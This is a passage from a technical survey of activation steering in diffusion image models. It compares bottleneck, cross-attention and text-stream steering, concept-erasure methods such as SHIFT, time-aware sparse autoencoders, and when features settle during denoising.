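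They also tested random shifts as large as the smile shift. Shifts in h-space changed the image only slightly and left it realistic, while shifts of the output distorted it severely. A likely reason is that a change at the bottleneck still passes through the second half of the network, which was trained to produce plausible predictions, while a change to the output gets no further processing in that pass.

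The evidence for these properties is mostly example pictures, many of them of aligned faces, with the eyes and mouth in about the same place. ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, was harder. In a model trained on it, a single orange, a group of oranges and a cut orange had different hidden states, and Kwon and colleagues had to collect similar images before they could learn a direction. Haas and colleagues also found the main directions of variation harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms than in models of faces.

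Even on faces, a direction that adds neatly to others may carry more than one attribute. Haas and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden states between generated faces with and without glasses, and used CLIP to score the edited images. The direction changed the glasses score by 0.32, but it changed the age score by 0.68 and the gender score by 0.66, presumably because the attributes occur together in the training data. They then removed the unwanted component by projection. For a direction v₁ and an unwanted direction v₂,

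new direction = v₁ − (v₁·v₂/‖v₂‖²) v₂.

Applying this to several unwanted attributes at once reduced the change in age to 0.13 and in gender to 0.07, while the glasses score still moved by 0.38. However, the change in the hat score rose from 0.14 to 0.36.

### What bypasses the bottleneck

Skip connections bypass the bottleneck (h-space), so an edit there controls only part of the image. Haas and colleagues swapped the complete sequence of bottleneck states between two runs while keeping each run's starting noise and added noise. This swapped high-level content such as gender but left the backgrounds in place.

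The skip connections bypass a bottleneck edit completely only within a single pass. The edit changes that pass's prediction and therefore the sample state, from which the next pass computes its skip features. Over a long run, the edit can reach parts of the image that it can't reach directly, although the backgrounds in the swap experiment survived the whole run.

Kwon and colleagues also trained shifts for other layers of the U-Net. Most layers in the first half produced hardly any visible change. The layers just before and after the bottleneck worked but were difficult to tune, and later layers produced severe artefacts. They prefer the bottleneck because it has the smallest grid and no skip connection feeds into it directly.

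The second half of the network has to combine steered bottleneck features with unsteered skip features, and these may no longer match. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the two sets of features normally have correlated sizes and that disturbing this relation causes visible artefacts. Adding a vector at right angles to a hidden state always makes the state longer. For example, adding such a vector of length 5 to a state of length 10 gives a state of length 11.2. *GeoNaviDiff* instead rotates the hidden state towards the edit, which keeps its length fixed.

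Sun and colleagues compared the methods using FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of images are from those of a reference set, so lower is better. On faces, *GeoNaviDiff* scored 26.8 against 53.9 for Asyrp, and on cars 18.9 against 28.5. Besides using rotation, *GeoNaviDiff* differs from Asyrp by taking its directions from a different kind of image generator and computing each shift from a parallel, unedited run. When Sun and colleagues added the components one at a time, the example images with rotation preserved the person's identity better, but these examples are weaker evidence for rotation than the FID scores might suggest.

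### Steering where the prompt enters

A model with cross-attention layers receives the prompt only through those layers. They occur throughout the network, so skip connections can't carry prompt information past all of them. Gaintseva and colleagues steer the output of every cross-attention layer at every step and report that this works better than steering self-attention layers or the other main components of each block.

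They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the larger SDXL, and SANA, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention, using 4,703 prompts designed to elicit inappropriate images. The table gives results without and with steering. Nudity is the number of exposed body parts an automatic detector found, and the last column measures image quality on ordinary captions while nudity was being suppressed.

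| Model | Nudity detections | Images flagged as inappropriate | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 → 7 | 48.9% → 25.6% | 14.0 → 13.0 |
| SDXL | 282 → 26 | 42.0% → 26.6% | 13.3 → 13.4 |
| SANA | 91 → 2 | 46.1% → 30.5% | 22.7 → 23.5 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the best earlier method in their comparison left 18 detections. Content in the broader category, which includes hate, violence and self-harm, fell by only a third to a half. For this category they averaged the vectors of all the types into one, and some types may not correspond to a single direction.

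These results also suggest that ordinary sampling does not cancel steering. Sampling took 30 steps with SDXL and 20 with SANA, and the sampler used the steered prediction in both parts of each step.

Strength matters here as much as layer. Gaintseva and colleagues subtract a multiple of each patch's component along the steering vector. Subtracting it once would set the component to zero. They subtract it twice, which reverses the component's sign but preserves the length of the patch's activation vector, which Sun and colleagues warn against changing. In the version shown in the table, they skip patches whose component is already negative.

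They compared this proportional rule with subtracting the same amount everywhere. Without steering, images made from Snoopy prompts had an average CLIP score for Snoopy of 78.5. A constant strength of 2 reduced it only to 72.7, while the proportional rule reduced it to 45.8. Constant steering also made images from ordinary captions worse, raising their FID from 14 to 55 when used against nudity at a strength of 2.

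Proportional steering still affected related characters. Removing Snoopy lowered the CLIP score of Mickey Mouse images only from 74.7 to 70.4, but the images differed noticeably from the originals (FID of about 90). SPM, which trains a small add-on to the model, changed Mickey much less (FID of 22) but left more of Snoopy (CLIP score of 60.9).

If the program doesn't skip any patches, the proportional edit amounts to multiplying the layer's output by a fixed matrix. Gaintseva and colleagues use one vector per layer at all steps for SDXL and SANA, and they point out that the matrix can then be merged into the layer's weights, so steering at every step requires no extra computation. The method depends on cross-attention. For models such as FLUX.1, which use joint attention, the nearest equivalent is steering the text stream. Bottleneck steering requires a U-Net but no prompt, and Haas and colleagues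 used it on models that take no text.

### Changing the sample state once

The program can edit the sample state directly instead of repeating an edit to hidden states at every step. The sampler carries a change to the sample state into later steps, so one edit may be enough.

| What the program changes | When it acts | What enters the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck or cross-attention output, ordinary sampler | At every steered step | The fraction 1 − r of the shift in the prediction |
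| Bottleneck, Asyrp | At every step in the editing interval | The whole shift in the prediction |
| Sample state | Once | The change to the state, multiplied by that step's bracket |

Each step multiplies a small change to the state by the bracket r + (1 − r)D′. When r = 0.98, the bracket is at least 0.98 in any direction where D′ is not negative, so the step keeps nearly all of the change. If the prediction is shifted instead, the step adds only 2% of that shift to the state. A single edit to the state can therefore be as effective as many edits to the hidden states, but whether it lasts depends on the brackets at all later steps.

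Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, invert a photograph to its starting noise, denoise it to a chosen step, change the sample state once and let the sampler finish. To find a direction for the change, they calculate how the bottleneck's hidden states respond to small changes in the sample state. The singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix of derivatives gives directions in the sample state, ordered by how strongly they move the hidden states. The method needs no labels, but someone has to look at the results to find out what each direction does.

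Adding such a direction v straight to the state x sometimes gave noisy images. Park and colleagues therefore add the change that v causes in the network's noise prediction, ε:

new x = x + γ[ε(x + v) − ε(x)],

where γ sets the strength. Edits at the first step changed coarse attributes such as age or species. Edits made after 40% of the noising timeline changed finer ones, such as facial expression or the colour of a nose. Directions taken from one image also worked on others at the first step, but transferred less well at the later one.

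*Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that later steps amplify an edit to the state, which can leave the finished image heavily oversaturated. To counter this, the group restored the original contrast in the predicted image and then computed the matching sample state. The one-step rule predicts this amplification in the few directions where D′ is above 1. Directions that strongly affect the hidden states may well be among them, although the group did not measure D′. Edits along random directions also seriously degraded the images.

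Editing the starting noise also takes more data than editing h-space when the direction comes from averaging. Haas and colleagues computed a smile direction in both. A few labelled examples were enough in h-space, but the starting noise needed more than 200 for a similar result.

When Park and colleagues gradually increased the strength of an edit in Stable Diffusion, some directions produced abrupt changes. They attribute this to the complicated geometry of the sample states. The two-valued example suggests a simpler possibility, that a small increase in strength may carry the state across a boundary between two outputs. Park and colleagues did not test this.

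## Whether one direction serves every step

A program often measures a steering vector at one noise level and then adds it at many others. Hidden states change greatly between pure noise and a nearly finished image, so a direction that represents Snoopy at the first step may represent something else at the twentieth. Using a separate vector for each step avoids this risk but takes more storage and recording time. Konovalova and colleagues need 57 megabytes to store one concept's vectors for one step of FLUX.1, so a set for all 28 steps of FLUX.1-dev would take about 1.6 gigabytes. Recording the first step takes about 0.6 seconds per prompt, compared with 13 seconds for a full run.

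Let u be the right direction at some later step and v the stored one, both of length 1, with cosine c between them. Adding αv pushes the hidden state by αc along u and by α√(1 − c²) at right angles to it. Raising α can restore the intended push along u, but each unit of that push comes with √(1 − c²)/c units of sideways push, which is about 0.5 when c = 0.9, 1.0 when c = 0.7 and 3.7 when c = 0.26. The harm depends on how strongly the rest of the network responds to the sideways push, which the cosine doesn't measure.

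### How SHIFT works

SHIFT, the method of Konovalova and colleagues, removes concepts from FLUX.1's images by steering the text stream. Each block adds an update R to the text stream's hidden state X, so its output is X + R. Steering could change either the update or the output. Suppose the aim is to turn prompt A's hidden states into prompt B's. Adding the difference between the two updates gives X_A + R_B, which still lacks X_B − X_A, the difference built up by earlier blocks. Adding the difference between the two outputs gives X_B + R_B, which is the block's output for prompt B.

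This is exact only for one pair of prompts at one block. SHIFT averages over many pairs, scales each token's direction to length 1, and steers all 19 double-stream blocks, so the state that enters a later block already contains earlier shifts. Steering the block output still worked better in tests than steering the output of joint attention. Both removed Snoopy about equally well, but steering joint attention changed other subjects more. Its FID between steered and unsteered images was 56 for dogs and 74 for Pikachu, compared with 37 and 40 for the block output.

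The strength is a product of three factors:

α = γ × k × p/(1 − p).

The user sets the base strength γ. The gate k is the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the concept's name, limited to between 0 and 0.15. A linear classifier at each block estimates p, the probability that the current hidden states still contain the concept. The last factor is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9, with a cap of 20. The strength therefore varies from step to step, weakening once the concept has gone, while the direction stays the same. After the addition, the program rescales each token's vector to its original length. Another vector shifts the summary of the prompt that modulates every block.

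The gate mainly protects unrelated prompts. With Snoopy as the target, it opened fully on every Snoopy prompt. On prompts about five other subjects, it opened fully only 1.5% of the time and stayed shut 47% of the time.

On FLUX.1-schnell, the four-step model, SHIFT reduced nudity detections from 612 to 105 on the 4,703 prompts that Gaintseva and colleagues also used. The best of five earlier methods left 342. FID on ordinary captions rose only from 31.6 to 31.9. Without the gate, detections fell further, to 85, but FID rose to 32.3. SHIFT also worked on prompts that don't name the concept. On FLUX.1-dev, it reduced detections from about 544 to 146 on the 4,631 prompts with no explicit reference to nudity.

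SHIFT can also erase several concepts at once by adding their vectors, each with its own gate. For seven categories of harmful content, this cut the share of inappropriate images from 40.6% to 14.0%. Konovalova and colleagues compared the directions for six categories and found an average cosine of 0.89 between pairs, so the sum pushes the hidden states along roughly one axis.

Small objects were harder to remove. At the strongest setting, hats still appeared in 48% of images, down from 90%, and much of the rest of the picture changed too.

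### One vector against a vector for each step

Konovalova and colleagues tested the timing of steering by erasing Snoopy from the four-step model's images. Their CLIP scores use a lower scale than Gaintseva and colleagues' scores, so unsteered Snoopy images score 28.0.

| Steps with text-stream steering | Vectors | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID from unsteered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.0 | – |
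| None | Prompt summary only | 26.5 | 70.3 |
| Last two | From the first step | 26.5 | 70.6 |
| First two | From the first step | 18.8 | 150.9 |
| All four | From the first step | 18.7 | 151.4 |
| All four | Separate for each step | 18.7 | 151.9 |

Using the first step's vector at every step removed Snoopy as well as using a separate vector for each step, and the side effects on the five other subjects were nearly the same. Konovalova and colleagues call this temporal invariance, but the table supports a weaker claim. Steering the text stream at the last two steps apparently added nothing, since shifting the prompt summary alone gave almost exactly the same scores. Almost any vector would have done as well at those steps. The two methods use the same vector at the first step by definition, so only the second step tests whether one vector can replace several. The table has no row for steering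 the first step alone, so the second step may not matter much either.

The measured directions change between steps. Their cosine with the first-step vector is highest at the second step and, for every concept, lowest at the third or fourth. At the second step, the lowest cosine for any combination of concept and block is 0.26. Two random directions would have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the later directions all keep some of the original, but at 0.26 most of a push along the first-step vector is perpendicular to the direction measured at the later step.

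Part of this turn may occur only because the two runs in each prompt pair diverge. Using a shared sample state, as Meral and colleagues did, would rule out that explanation.

Transfer between distilled and undistilled models suggests how much misalignment steering can tolerate. Konovalova and colleagues compared the first-step vectors for nudity in FLUX.1-schnell and in FLUX.1-dev, which they treat as its undistilled counterpart. The average cosine similarity across blocks is 0.71, against 0.25 for vectors of different concepts. On FLUX.1-dev, the model's own vectors reduced nudity detections from 605 to 152, and the vectors from FLUX.1-schnell reduced them to 156. At a cosine of 0.71, the part of a transferred vector perpendicular to the model's own vector is about as large as the part along it. The transferred vectors still worked almost as well, so similar results are weak evidence that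 two vectors point the same way.

However, both vectors come from pure noise, so the experiment shows that a direction transfers between models at one noise level. It does not show whether a direction transfers equally well between noise levels.

### Why late changes to the text stream matter little

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced which earlier parts of the network activate a given feature at each step. Each block contains an MLP, a small network that processes every token separately. For each MLP, they trained a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They chose a feature in the image stream, such as one for cat eyes, and fixed the attention pattern and a few other quantities at their values from the forward pass being studied. The remaining computation is linear, so the feature's input is exactly the sum of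 a constant and contributions from earlier features, the prompt, the sample state and the transcoders' errors.

In an attribution analysis of 20 prompts at each of FLUX.1-schnell's four steps, sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the total attribution at the first step and 5.4% at the last. The share of links that cross between the text and image streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0%.

The result of a direct intervention is consistent with this. Suppressing the text-stream features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done at the first two steps and from none when done at the last two.

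The prompt still influences the image at that point because earlier steps have already put its content into the sample state. Once the image tokens contain the beginnings of a cat, the network can continue generating it with little input from the text. This explains the result with SHIFT, whose directions rotate most at the steps where the text stream contributes least, so an outdated vector does little harm there.

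The 5.4% figure describes the inputs to selected features, not the prompt's share of influence on the finished picture. The transcoders capture those inputs only partly. In the graphs for image-stream features, sparse features account for 46% of the input and various errors for another 30%. The graphs also stop before FLUX.1's 38 single-stream blocks and leave out the prompt's effect on where the model attends. The cat experiment depends much less on these simplifications because Mazur and colleagues judged it on finished images.

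The shift from text to image is slower in some models. At matching noise levels, the text stream's share falls from 77.9% to 6.1% in FLUX.1-dev, but only from 91.5% to 36.1% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A direction that has changed by the last steps could therefore matter more in Stable Diffusion. Konovalova and colleagues used first-step vectors to reduce nudity detections from 267 to 29 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but they compared such vectors with separate ones for each step only on the four-step FLUX.1 model.

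A concept can also involve several directions within a single step. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues found some text features that respond to the words "baseball bat" and others that respond to associated words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the features for the object's name replaced or removed the bat in 45.8% of images. Suppressing the associated features left the bat's shape but turned it into something like a plain wooden stick in 87.5% of images. Suppressing both groups left a recognisable bat in only 2.1% of images.

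Turning a dog into a cat also took two changes. Suppressing the dog features produced a cat in only one of 36 images. Reversing a feature that normally suppresses cats on dog prompts never produced one. Making both changes produced a cat in 36.1% of images, although this test also used different strengths. A vector averaged from prompt pairs may include all of these changes, but only in fixed proportions.

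Choosing features by their links to the target gave a smaller advantage over simpler selection rules. Mazur and colleagues used prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which the model tends to draw red. The requested colour appeared in 36.2% of images without steering and in 56.2% when they suppressed one feature for red. Also suppressing three linked text features raised this to 82.1%. Replacing those three with features that tend to be active together with the red one gave 76.7%, which is not significantly lower, but destroyed the object more often, in 21.7% of images against 13.8%.

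### Sparse autoencoders that take account of time

If a concept's direction changes from step to step, sparse autoencoders should find different features at different steps. Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each step. This approach makes few assumptions, but it doesn't match features at one step with features at the next, so later designs try to use one dictionary of features for all steps.

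*TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) rescales and shifts the hidden state according to the noise level before it enters the encoder. The decoder stays the same, so each feature keeps one direction at every step and only the way the encoder detects it varies. On PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, this lowered the mean squared reconstruction error on new images from 0.0126 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.962 to 0.964. A dictionary without time information did nearly as well, which suggests that many directions in this model remain usable throughout the run.

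The same kind of rescaling gave a different result in the text stream of FLUX.1. Without rescaling, Mazur and colleagues' transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

Average reconstruction can also hide a sudden change. An earlier version of *TIDE*, by Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), reports that the active features change abruptly at the step where contours form.

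In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add a learned vector for the current step to the h-space hidden state before encoding it, but they train only on the noisier half of the noise levels. They describe the variation over that range as limited, and the added vector improved reconstruction only slightly. This supports the view that a direction stays stable early in a run, but they did not test the later steps.

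The main measurement is precision, the change in the target attribute's score divided by the average change in other attributes. CASL scored 4.5 for smiles against 3.2 for Asyrp, and 1.06 against 0.94 for big noses. Each figure comes from 32 images, with results that vary widely. CASL also adds its shift only once during sampling, whereas Asyrp steers over an interval, so the sparse features may not be the only reason for the difference.

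Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) measured change over time more directly in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*. They recorded a cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points of a 50-step run. After they normalised each point separately, predicting that the hidden state would stay the same from one point to the next explained 57% of its variance, and the best linear prediction explained 67%. Over the full run, the hidden states fall into two phases. The first lasts 10 to 15 steps, and the second covers the remaining steps, where the states differ mainly in scale. These figures describe whole hidden states rather than the direction of any one concept, but they suggest that one direction could work throughout a phase while the right strength varies.

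Their method, ReSAE, keeps the first hidden state and replaces each later one by the part that the linear prediction misses:

r_i = h_i − (W_i h_(i−1) + b_i).

One sparse autoencoder then learns features for the whole sequence. If something enters the image at the third recorded point and persists in a predictable way, it appears once in this sequence instead of at every later point. Undoing the subtraction turns each feature into a path of directions. With u_i for the feature's own contribution at point i, the path is

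direction_i = W_i × direction_(i−1) + u_i.

Steering a single feature then means adding a different vector at each step, with the model's own dynamics supplying most of the change.

In ReSAE, 64% of features concentrate at least three fifths of their change between two neighbouring points, compared with 4% in a dictionary trained on the unprocessed sequences. This comparison favours ReSAE because its training and the measurement use the same linear prediction. When Yeung and colleagues measured plain differences between points instead, the figures were 59% for ReSAE and 37% for the other dictionary.

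They also switched the prompt, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four points in the run, and tested whether a classifier could identify that point from the resulting change in the features. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| Dictionary | One feature spans all steps | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance of hidden states explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step | No | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
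| ReSAE | Yes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Shared by all steps | Yes | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Whole unprocessed sequences | Yes | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Separate dictionaries have an easy advantage in telling the time step from feature activity, because each feature belongs to one step. ReSAE keeps much of this timing information while following a feature through the run. On a diffusion transformer, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.51 for a dictionary like TIDE's and 0.33 for guessing. However, better timing information didn't clearly improve control. At equal distortion of the image, most differences in steering between the designs were within the margin of error.

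*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL. A small adapter adjusts the input from each block, and a bias that depends on the step and block affects which features activate. The shared dictionary left 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49.2% for four separate dictionaries. The separate dictionaries came from a one-step version of the model and ran in that setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing.

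The time-dependent bias had little effect on which features were selected. When Lei and Yao selected a concept's features from two different time windows, the overlap was 0.735 with the bias and 0.720 without it. However, the five features that best represented a concept changed during a run. In the earliest of the four blocks, their overlap with the first step's top five fell from 0.746 to 0.485, and it also fell in the other blocks. Activity shifted from the earliest block towards later ones. A fixed dictionary can therefore describe a changing concept by using different entries at different steps.

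Their steering uses this by selecting ten features for the concept at each block and subtracting their decoder columns, weighted partly by how active each feature is at that moment. The columns stay fixed, but their weighted sum can point in a different direction at each step and image location. This reduced the number of images with detected nudity from 139 to 1, and the remaining detection was a foot. These are counts of images from SDXL, so they aren't comparable with SHIFT's counts of body parts.

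### What decides whether one vector is enough

Whether one direction works at every step depends mostly on where in the model it is applied. FLUX.1's text stream starts every pass from the same encoder vectors, so the word "Snoopy" is as available at the first step as at the last. In tests by Konovalova and colleagues, linear classifiers on this stream ranked a prompt with the concept above one without it about 95% of the time at the first step, and less reliably later. Hidden states that follow the image are different, because there is no image yet at the first step. For example, one of ReSAE's late features responds to necklaces on display busts and is strongest at the last recorded point. A vector measured on pure noise is unlikely to capture such a feature.

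The test is harder when there are more steps. With four steps, a first-step vector has to work for at most one more step that matters, whereas with 28 it has to work at many noise levels while the prompt still has influence. First-step vectors removed three quarters of the detections on FLUX.1-dev, and Gaintseva and colleagues used one vector per layer throughout runs of 20 and 30 steps. One vector can clearly be good enough on longer runs, but separate vectors might do better. Repeating the Snoopy comparison on FLUX.1-dev or Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be a much stronger test.

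The concept also matters. Snoopy is a favourable case because the prompt names the character and early steps determine whether it appears. Results for styles are more mixed. SHIFT reduced the share of images that a language model recognised as Van Gogh's style from 80% to 20%. Lei and Yao found that styles were spread over many features, and that using 50 features per block instead of 10 generally weakened a style without removing it.

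A vector measured at the first step is a sensible default for a named object in the text stream. For details that appear late, or for hidden states that change with the image, it is safer to measure a vector at the noise levels where the program will add it. One vector per phase may be enough where hidden states fall into two phases, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, though Yeung and colleagues did not test that.

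## Which steps decide which features

Steering can change a feature only before it settles, so the choice of steps depends on when that happens. Papers measure this timing in three ways that are easy to confuse. A feature is readable once a program can detect it in the hidden states. It is changeable while steering can still alter it in the finished sample. It is selectively changeable while steering can alter it and leave most of the rest of the sample unchanged.

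These times can be far apart. In the two-valued example, the outcome of a run can be read before the first step, yet an early push still changes it. The same holds for any deterministic sampler, because without a push the starting noise and the prompt fix the whole picture. Detecting a feature early therefore shows only where the run is heading. It can also be possible to change a feature before it is possible to change that feature alone. In the theory of critical windows, an animal's species can settle before its colour, so an early push meant to change a brown cat's colour may also produce a dog.

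### Where objects go

Tinaz and colleagues tested both reading and changing activations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 denoising steps. To test reading, they took 5,000 captions and predicted where the object named by each noun would appear in the picture. At each location in the hidden-state grid, they looked up the objects associated with the most active autoencoder features, and marked the location if those objects resembled the noun. They then compared the marked area with the object's area in the finished image, as outlined by segmentation software. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together.

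Features from the middle block scored about 0.26 at the first step, before the sampler had updated the state and while the clean-sample prediction still showed nothing recognisable. For two masks of equal size, that score means about 41% of each lies inside the other. Some of the overlap may occur because the main object in a photograph tends to be near the centre. By the halfway step the score had almost stopped rising, partly because the reference outlines contain errors.

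To test how steering changes the image, the researchers divided the run into the first 40% of steps, the middle 40% and the last 20%, and steered the network's middle block during one stage at a time. The layout test tried to move each of ten everyday objects into each quarter of the image, then used a segmentation network to locate the object's centre. The table also gives results for style. LPIPS measures how much the steered and unsteered images differ.

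| Steps steered | Object in the intended quarter | Style score rose | Average rise in style score | LPIPS in the style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Guessing would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time. Ten objects and four quarters make 40 combinations, and if Tinaz and colleagues tried each once, guessing would reach 35% or more about one time in ten. The middle-stage result is therefore compatible with no control, while the early-stage result is far above chance. Layout can be read at the first step and can still be changed during the early stage.

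The strength was 4,000 for the early layout edits, 400 for the middle ones and 1,000 for the last. These numbers don't compare directly, because the program multiplies them by the size of the autoencoder's scores at that location. The middle edits may simply have been weaker, but they visibly distorted the pictures without moving the objects. In one image, an attempt to move a large book into the top-left quarter turned a tea cup there into a second book. The existing book's position had settled by then, although the contents of that quarter could still change.

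Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early edits had to be so strong because information bypasses them through the U-Net's skip connections and the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance.

### When style can change

The style test used three features from the halfway step, chosen by looking at the images that activated them most: a cartoon look, sea and sand, and paintings. Each feature was added at every location. For the early and final stages, the test used the features whose object labels were most similar to those of the three. An edit to one of the 1,000 test prompts counted as a success if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels by any amount. The text of the paper's appendix swaps the early and final success rates, but the results for individual features support the order in the table.

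Tinaz and colleagues conclude that style can be changed only in the middle steps, but their figures support a milder claim. Any rise in style score counts as a success, so a change unrelated to style would succeed about half the time. Success rates of 69% and 78% are therefore weak, though better than chance. Dividing the average rise in style score by LPIPS gives 0.011 for the first stage, 0.055 for the middle and 0.053 for the last. By this rough measure, steering the last steps is about as selective as steering the middle ones but has less effect. Even over a wide range of strengths, steering the cartoon feature in the last steps changed only minor textures.

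The failure of early steering is harder to interpret. At every strength the researchers tried, it rearranged the picture without giving it the style. Perhaps style can't be changed that early, but the researchers may also have used the wrong features. They picked the middle features by eye and matched the early ones by object names, which describe a painting style poorly. The early features also came from an autoencoder trained only on the first step, but the program used them for 20 steps. Features were also less distinct at the first step, where the average similarity between their labels was 0.433, compared with 0.344 at the last step.

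Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, restrict style steering to later steps by design. They leave Stable Diffusion 1.5 frozen and train a small network that turns the prompt into a short code, v, of 16 numbers. The code sets a scale γ and a shift β for each channel in the middle and second half of the U-Net, and the program adds

s × f × (γh + β)

to the hidden states, where h is the normalised hidden state and s is the strength. The gate f depends only on the step. It is near zero early in the run and rises smoothly towards the end. Because γ multiplies h, this is more flexible than adding a fixed vector. Training takes about 250 example images per style and 20 minutes on one graphics card.

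The steering method was compared with LoRA, a common method that trains a small change to the model's weights. Both used about the same number of trained parameters and the same Art Nouveau images. Style shift is the rise in CLIP similarity to real examples of the style. Each row of the table compares the two methods at settings that preserved the original image about equally well.

| Similarity to original, steering | Similarity to original, LoRA | Style shift, steering | Style shift, LoRA | Advantage of steering |
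|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.0125 | 0.0094 | 33% |
| 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.0240 | 0.0170 | 41% |
| 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.0449 | 0.0249 | 80% |

The last pair is slightly mismatched because LoRA kept its images closer to the originals. Extending LoRA's trend to a similarity of 0.867 would reduce the advantage to about 70%. LoRA also became erratic at high settings, where raising the setting made the style weaker. With steering, every increase in strength raised the style shift and lowered the similarity in all four styles tested.

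It is unclear how much of this comes from timing. A LoRA changes the weights for the whole run, so the comparison varies both the kind of change and the steps at which it acts. Removing the gate tests the effect of timing more directly. Wu and Summa report that without the gate, strong steering disrupted the content and the smooth trade-off was lost. Selectivity therefore seems to depend on limiting steering in the early steps, at least at high strength.

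The smooth response also fits the earlier calculation for gradual features such as brightness, where late pushes have the largest effect.

### Switching the prompt partway

Changing the prompt during the run can also show when a feature settles. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) start with a base prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person". At a chosen step they replace it with "a realistic photo of an old person" and keep the new prompt until the end. Concept Insertion Success (CIS) is the share of runs in which a vision-language model detects the added concept, here old age, in the final image. They use 100 starting noises for each combination of concept and base prompt, leaving out any that produce the concept from the base prompt alone. If too few remain, they also use negative guidance,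 which pushes the base image away from the concept.

Repeating this for every step gives a curve. The horizontal axis, τ, runs from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. τ₅₀ is the latest point at which a switch still works half the time, so a high τ₅₀ means the model commits early. The study covers five image models and about 800 combinations of concept and context. The curves changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts or used other vision-language models to judge the images.

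Style, weather, season, time of day and colour commit earliest. Gender and age settle around the middle, and accessories later still.

| Model | Accessories, 70% success | Accessories, 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | τ = 0.58 | τ = 0.46 |
| SDXL | τ = 0.53 | τ = 0.41 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | τ = 0.62 | τ = 0.53 |

In SDXL, a prompt for an accessory still succeeds half the time when it is introduced 59% of the way through the run. For physical traits in Stable Diffusion 3.5, that point comes only 31% of the way through (τ₅₀ = 0.69). The two flow models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, generally fixed features earlier and more abruptly than the diffusion models. This comparison partly reflects their noise schedules, because the same τ can correspond to different noise levels in different models.

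Averages over a category hide large differences between contexts. In SDXL, the prompt has to mention a horse earlier in denoising than a cat to place it in a living room, and it has to mention medical scrubs earlier for a street scene than for a hospital. This agrees with the two-valued example, where a rarer outcome needs a larger push. The time limit for changing style also depended on the picture. A new style stopped affecting a bowl of fruit at about the halfway point but continued to affect a kitchen interior for longer.

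Sammani and colleagues also measured selectivity, using 88 pairs of prompts and 20 starting noises for each. They chose the switching step by how often insertion succeeds there. Both scores in the table are CLIP similarities, and the second compares the change in the image with the change in the prompt.

| Success rate at the switching step | Similarity to the unedited image | Match with the requested change |
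|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.934 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| 70% | 0.835 | 0.168 |
| 90% | 0.768 | 0.196 |

The recommended switching point is where 50% to 70% of edits succeed. An established editing method that works through attention maps scored 0.867 and 0.098, so switching at the 50% point was better on both measures. The table shows a gradual trade-off between edit success and side effects, with no sharply bounded window in which edits have no side effects. The averages also include images in which the edit failed, which stay very similar to the original, so late switching appears to preserve images better than it does.

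The reverse test starts with the concept in the prompt and later removes it. Removal stops working considerably earlier in denoising than insertion. One likely reason is that the base prompt is still compatible with the concept. For example, "a person" also describes an old person, so switching to that prompt doesn't push the image back towards youth. Subtracting a steering vector does push the image away from the concept, so it might remove a feature at later steps than a prompt change can.

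### What a prompt switch reveals about hidden states

A prompt switch gives weaker evidence about steering than a change to the hidden states does. The new prompt stays in place until the end, so success after a switch at τ = 0.8 reflects all the remaining steps and doesn't show that steering around τ = 0.8 would be enough. The change in success rate between nearby switch times is more informative about particular steps. For accessories in SDXL, success drops from 70% to 50% when the switch moves from τ = 0.53 to 0.41, which is about five of the 40 steps. Tinaz and colleagues isolate the stages directly by steering in only one at a time.

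A new prompt also acts on many layers at once, and the network computes a new response to it at every step, as it learned to do in training. If the new prompt produces the feature, then some change to the hidden states can still produce it, but we don't know which layer or direction to change, or whether a fixed vector would work.

Failure is even harder to interpret. A prompt introduced late may fail because the network hardly uses the text by then, as Mazur and colleagues found in FLUX.1-schnell, even if changing the image features would still work. The results on style suggest the same, since prompts for a new style stop working early in the run, while Wu and Summa change style by changing image features late in the run.

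Prompt switching and activation steering also perform differently in music. Staniszewski and colleagues used prompt switching as a baseline for their audio models, switching earlier to make the edit stronger. Steering only the few cross-attention layers that control musical concepts balanced adding the concept with preserving the original piece better than prompt switching did.

### Video and robot actions

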